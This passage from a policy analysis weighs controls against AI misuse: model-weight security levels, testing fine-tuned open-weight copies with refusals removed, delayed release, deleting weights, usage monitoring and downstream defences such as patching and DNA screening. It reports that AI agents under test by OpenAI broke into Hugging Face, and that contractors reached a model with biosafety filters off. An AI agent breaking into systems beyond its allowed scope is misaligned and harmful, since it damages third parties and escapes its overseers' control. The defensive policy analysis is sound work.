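The burden rises steeply with each security level. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and it reduces convenience and productivity more. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the company is serving customers. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

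RAND's experts disagreed about the higher security levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everybody, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. Some called limits on outgoing data extremely useful, while others said the limits would not work and would severely hamper normal use.

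A rough calculation shows why both views are reasonable. The compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes, which a thief could copy in about three hours at one gigabit a second. Limiting outgoing data to one megabit a second would stretch that to more than four months. But a company that sends 50 tokens a second to each of 10,000 simultaneous users, at about four bytes per token, needs 16 megabits a second to serve them. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy the weights in about eight days. A tight limit therefore suits a laboratory that uses a model only internally much better than one that sells access.

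A newer design, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), starts from that case. This first draft sets requirements for a laboratory that is close to automating its own research and earns more from using its models than from selling access. The laboratory's network would have no outside connections. The weights would sit in separate enclaves, each in a single building, with a physical cap on outgoing data. Staff would carry larger transfers by hand on encrypted storage devices.

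Thiergart and colleagues plan for an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. They focus on preparations that take years, such as buildings and new chip designs, because laboratories could not complete these in an emergency. They are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. A designer should therefore assume that, until at least 2028, the most capable states could steal a leading model if they made it a top priority.

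The laboratories say that they have tightened security in 2026. In August OpenAI said that its measures for more capable models included stronger protection and encryption of weights, restricted access to networks and tools, and more monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks and therefore needed stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Anthropic built its policy on commitments to protect weights more strictly against theft once a model passes a given capability level. According to the blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version covers insider threats and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and it cites RAND's SL4 security level in that recommendation.

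An outsider can't tell from general statements like these which RAND level a company has reached. An agreement that relied on weight security would need independent testers who try to steal the weights, and governments might hesitate to let foreign inspectors learn how the defences work.

Even perfect security for model weights would leave two gaps. A state can demand the weights from a laboratory on its own territory, so security protects mainly against other states and criminals. Know-how also leaks more easily than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that people can pass on some training methods in a short conversation, whereas a company can lock away weights because they are a single digital object. A leaked method would not give a rival the model, but it could help the rival train one faster.

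### Testing a modified copy before publication

Before publishing weights, a developer can do what an attacker would do: remove the refusals, train the model further, give it good tools and measure the result. This test does not by itself change any of the four times, but it lets the developer see, before deciding whether to publish, what others could turn the model into.

Such tests are rare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing a maliciously fine-tuned copy before release. Their review came out in August 2026 but draws mostly on work up to 2025, so it may miss more recent tests. They warn that without a common standard, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in ordinary tests.

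Cost is a weak reason to skip the test. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget of $1 million to $10 million, and some developers already spend that much on training. Xiaomi reported spending $2.6 million on one training stage for a single model. A smaller developer could remove the refusals for perhaps $100 and test the result with a good harness, which would reveal most of what an unskilled attacker could get. Delay is a stronger objection for a developer in a hurry. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch, but two weeks of additional training plus repeated tests would delay a release by a month or more.

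A good result can also become outdated. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have mainly studied fine-tuning, although attackers can also merge models, remove parts of them or change how the weights are stored. Better harnesses will also appear after the release, and Booz Allen's ranking showed how much a harness can add to a model's capability. A developer should therefore leave a margin between the measured capability and the level it considers dangerous. It should also set that level before seeing the results, because it will be under pressure to interpret them generously when the release is nearly finished.

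### Delaying or withholding publication

Delaying the publication of weights gives defenders more time to prepare. Open-weight models are about four to seven months behind closed ones at cyberattacks. If every developer waited another four months before publishing, defenders would have eight to eleven months. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights only about 12 days after it began selling access to the model, which is too little time for most organisations to prepare.

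The delay only works if competitors wait too. If Moonshot waits and DeepSeek publishes a similar model, attackers will use DeepSeek's. A company can do little alone unless it is clearly ahead of all other open-weight developers. Governments could agree on a common waiting period for models that pass a certain capability level. The United States and China would have to take part, because most of the leading models come from those two countries.

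A developer can use the waiting period to give some users access first. OpenAI does one version of this with GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, which it restricts to defensive tasks such as reviewing code and blocks from writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI plans to give trusted users fuller access later. An open-weight developer could give software companies access before publishing the weights, so that they have the first chance to find flaws in their own products.

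Casper and colleagues describe some intermediate forms of release, none of which works well for large models yet:

- The developer publishes most of the model but keeps part of it on its own servers, so that it can still refuse service. Communication between the two parts slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct a small missing part.
- Secure hardware runs the model only on approved machines, which few users have.
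- The developer publishes an encrypted model and keeps the sole ability to encrypt the users' questions. Current methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and K3.1 Pro is about a hundred thousand times larger.

A developer can also decide never to release a model. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic held an unreleased model, which the company called one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. Withholding a model keeps its capability from the public, but a thief could still steal the weights, and would value them more than those of a released model. A laboratory should guard such models at least as well as its products, or delete the ones it no longer needs.

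### The case for publishing weights

Withholding weights has drawbacks. Much of what researchers know about tampering comes from open-weight models, because outsiders cannot freely fine-tune closed ones. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Open weights also increase competition and keep a few companies from deciding who may use a model. A business can switch suppliers or run the model itself, and a hospital can analyse patient records on its own computers without sending them to anyone.

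Defenders also benefit. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found planted flaws for less than a tenth of what the closed models cost. A small software company that doesn't qualify for OpenAI's trusted programme can use a model like that to check its own code.

Supporters of publication also argue that the added risk is often small, because if a similar model is already public, one more release gives an attacker little they could not already download. There is evidence for this. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss was at most slightly better than existing open-weight models on most biology tests. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices with the leading models of mid-2025 did not clearly do better than novices with only the internet.

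Critics of publication reply that nobody can undo it, whereas a company that finds a problem in a closed model can switch the model off. For example, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack only a week later but has since deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role. The reassuring studies also describe models from 2025, and open-weight models have since become much better at long cyberattacks.

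Comparing each release only with the one before can also hide a large cumulative increase. If five successive models each raise an attacker's success rate by a tenth, none looks alarming next to its predecessor, but the success rate with the fifth is 61 per cent above the starting point. It is better to compare each release with the best model available on a fixed date, which a regulator could choose and then leave unchanged for several years.

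Criminals and state-affiliated hackers already misuse open-weight models, but there is no public case of a published model helping someone make a biological weapon. Judging by this record, publication is easy to defend for models that add little to what was public on the fixed date, but hard to defend for the first model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, because one mistaken release is enough and cannot be undone. Models with strong cyber capabilities fall in between because they also help defenders. For these, delaying publication and giving defenders early access seems better than a ban.

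### Deleting weights that already exist

The September 2026 proposal that borrowed the idea of breakout time from the debate over Iran's nuclear programme goes beyond limiting new models. Its author favours destroying at least the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models, arguing that models this capable would greatly speed up work on dangerous successors. Deletion would also stop other developers from collecting more of these models' answers for distillation, though they would keep the answers they already had.

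Deleting weights resembles diluting Iran's 20 per cent uranium, because both force a violator to repeat work already done. A state with 10,000 chips and no weights would need about ten months to pre-train a 10²⁶-FLOP model, so deletion would turn an undetectable violation into a slow and visible one. With 100,000 chips it would need only 29 days, so deletion delays a violation much less if the state keeps its largest data centres. The Arms Control Association points out that restrictions could not undo Iran's knowledge of how to build a bomb. Engineers who trained a deleted model would also know how to train it again, probably with fewer mistakes.

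Deleting model weights cannot set anyone back further than the best published model, because people all over the world have copies of it. On general computer work, K3.1 Pro already matches the leading closed models, so deleting those would gain almost nothing. On cyberattacks, deleting them would set violators back roughly four to seven months, which is how far open-weight models trail. The gain could be larger for automated AI research if the strongest closed models are well ahead there, but no good public measure of that gap exists.

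Deletion is also hard to verify. Inspectors could watch a company erase its disks, but they could not prove that no copy remained elsewhere. A government that cheated would hold a model that its rivals had destroyed, so each side would have a strong reason to keep a secret copy. Deletion is more credible if only a few people have handled the model, in a building with tight limits on outgoing data and records of every transfer. Good weight security from the start would therefore make later deletion easier to verify.

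### Monitoring how people use models

When a developer runs its own model, it can see what customers ask for and close their accounts, so it can detect and respond to misuse faster. Anthropic (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. The company thinks attackers gain more from working faster, against more targets and with fewer people, than from writing new exploits. That makes a high volume of activity one of the more useful warning signs.

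Detecting unauthorised access can take far longer than ending it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors used a flaw to get unauthorised access to Anthropic's models. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic found out from an outside tip in April 2026 and then contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. If someone had, the fast response would have helped little, because Anthropic could not have shut down the stolen copy.

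For open-weight models, the company that rents out the chips is often the only one that can notice misuse. It can check who its customers are, keep records of large rentals and respond to complaints from victims. A fast campaign against 1,000 networks would take hundreds of chips or more, an unusual order from an unknown customer. An attack on a single network could use eight newer chips for a day or two, and thousands of legitimate customers rent that much.

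Looking more closely would reduce customers' privacy. A cloud company that read its customers' prompts would see medical records, legal advice and trade secrets, and would lose customers to competitors that promised not to look. Identity checks on large rentals are much less intrusive, but they only reveal who rented the chips. They also don't cover violators who own their chips or rent them in a country without such rules.

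Websites that host models can take down copies that someone has modified to remove refusals. Casper and colleagues describe methods for tracing which model a modified copy came from, which would help, but they note that Hugging Face struggles to find all the models that break its rules. Takedowns are worthwhile against casual users, who may give up, but they would delay a competent group by at most the half-day it takes to remove the refusals themselves.

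### Making the later steps harder

Controls on what happens after conversion have the big advantage of working no matter where the violator got the model, whether its weights were published, stolen or developed in a state's own laboratory.

For cyberattacks, the most useful such control is faster patching. Many successful attacks use flaws that the software's maker has already fixed. RAND describes ransomware attacks between 2015 and 2018 that relied on flaws identified in 2010 to 2012, and a breach at the password company LastPass that began with a flaw fixed more than two years earlier. AI makes these delays more dangerous. Judging by K3.1 Pro's ExploitBench score, a published model can already do much of the work of turning a known flaw into an attack, so organisations may now have days instead of weeks to install a patch once a flaw is public.

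Software updates can interrupt services, and they don't stop every attack. Hospitals and factories often use equipment whose makers no longer supply updates. Attackers can also use stolen passwords, which updates don't fix, or flaws that nobody else has discovered. But defenders can use the same models to look for those flaws, and because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, defenders with early access to closed models get a head start.

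The timing rule also applies inside the network under attack. There, time is counted from the break-in, so conversion time no longer matters, and detection and response together have to take less time than the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the hardened simulated network took 15.4 hours. A security team that notices an intruder after four hours and isolates the affected computers in another two would stop an attack of that length. A team that only works office hours might not notice until the attack was over. This standard is demanding, but some organisations can meet it, which is not true of a two-week international response.

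For biological weapons, the main equivalent is DNA synthesis screening. Companies that make custom DNA compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Screening lengthens the time to harm because a group that is refused has to find another source. It can also shorten the time to detection, since a suspicious order may be the first outward sign of a project that uses no diverted chips. Hong and colleagues gave their participants all the materials they needed, so their trial did not include this obstacle.

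Screening DNA orders works better when more suppliers take part. Many countries leave screening to the companies, so a determined customer can look for one that doesn't check. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA in-house, which escape screening unless the manufacturer builds it in. A state can avoid screening by using its own facilities. Making screening compulsory for suppliers and machines would block many of these routes for novices and small groups, who depend most on ordinary commercial services. It would require staff to review orders and cause some delay for legitimate researchers.

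Mass persuasion requires an audience, so the later step to control is access to that audience. Social media companies can look for networks of fake accounts and remove them, which shortens the time it takes to detect and respond to a campaign. They will sometimes remove real people's accounts by mistake, and they cannot stop a government from reaching people through broadcasters it controls.

### Matching controls to threats

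No control covers every threat, and some controls matter only while the weights are private. For each threat, the table lists the controls most likely to help when a deadline for detecting diverted compute does not.

| Threat | Most useful controls | What they change | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic abuse images | Removing modified models from websites; prosecution | Conversion time, slightly; response time | Moderators and investigators | Copies circulate elsewhere |
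| Cyberattack on a weakly defended network | Faster software repair | Time to harm | Interrupted services; replacing old equipment | Stolen passwords and undiscovered flaws |
| Cyberattack on a hardened network | Security staff who can isolate computers within hours | Detection and response times, at the target | Round-the-clock staff | No public test against AI attackers |
| Campaign against many networks | Misuse monitoring by developers; identity checks on large chip rentals | Detection and response times | Customers' privacy | Privately owned chips; many small rentals |
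| Cyberattack with a model better than any published one | Weight security; delayed publication with early access for defenders | Access to weights; time for defenders to prepare | Slower research; later benefits from open weights | The most capable states can probably still steal weights; competitors may publish |
| Biological weapon made by novices | Compulsory DNA synthesis screening; testing modified copies and withholding dangerous ones | Time to harm; access to weights | Delayed orders; lost research and competition | Suppliers that don't screen; models already published |
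| Biological weapon made by a state or trained specialists | Weight security and withholding; intelligence on people and materials | Access to weights; detection time | Secrecy and expensive security | A state may have its own model, materials and experts |
| Mass persuasion | Removing networks of fake accounts | Detection and response times | Mistaken removals | Governments that control their own media |
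| Automated AI research | SL5 security; deleting unpublished weights; limits on chips | Access to weights; conversion time | Isolated laboratories; loss of useful models | Secret copies; engineers' knowledge |
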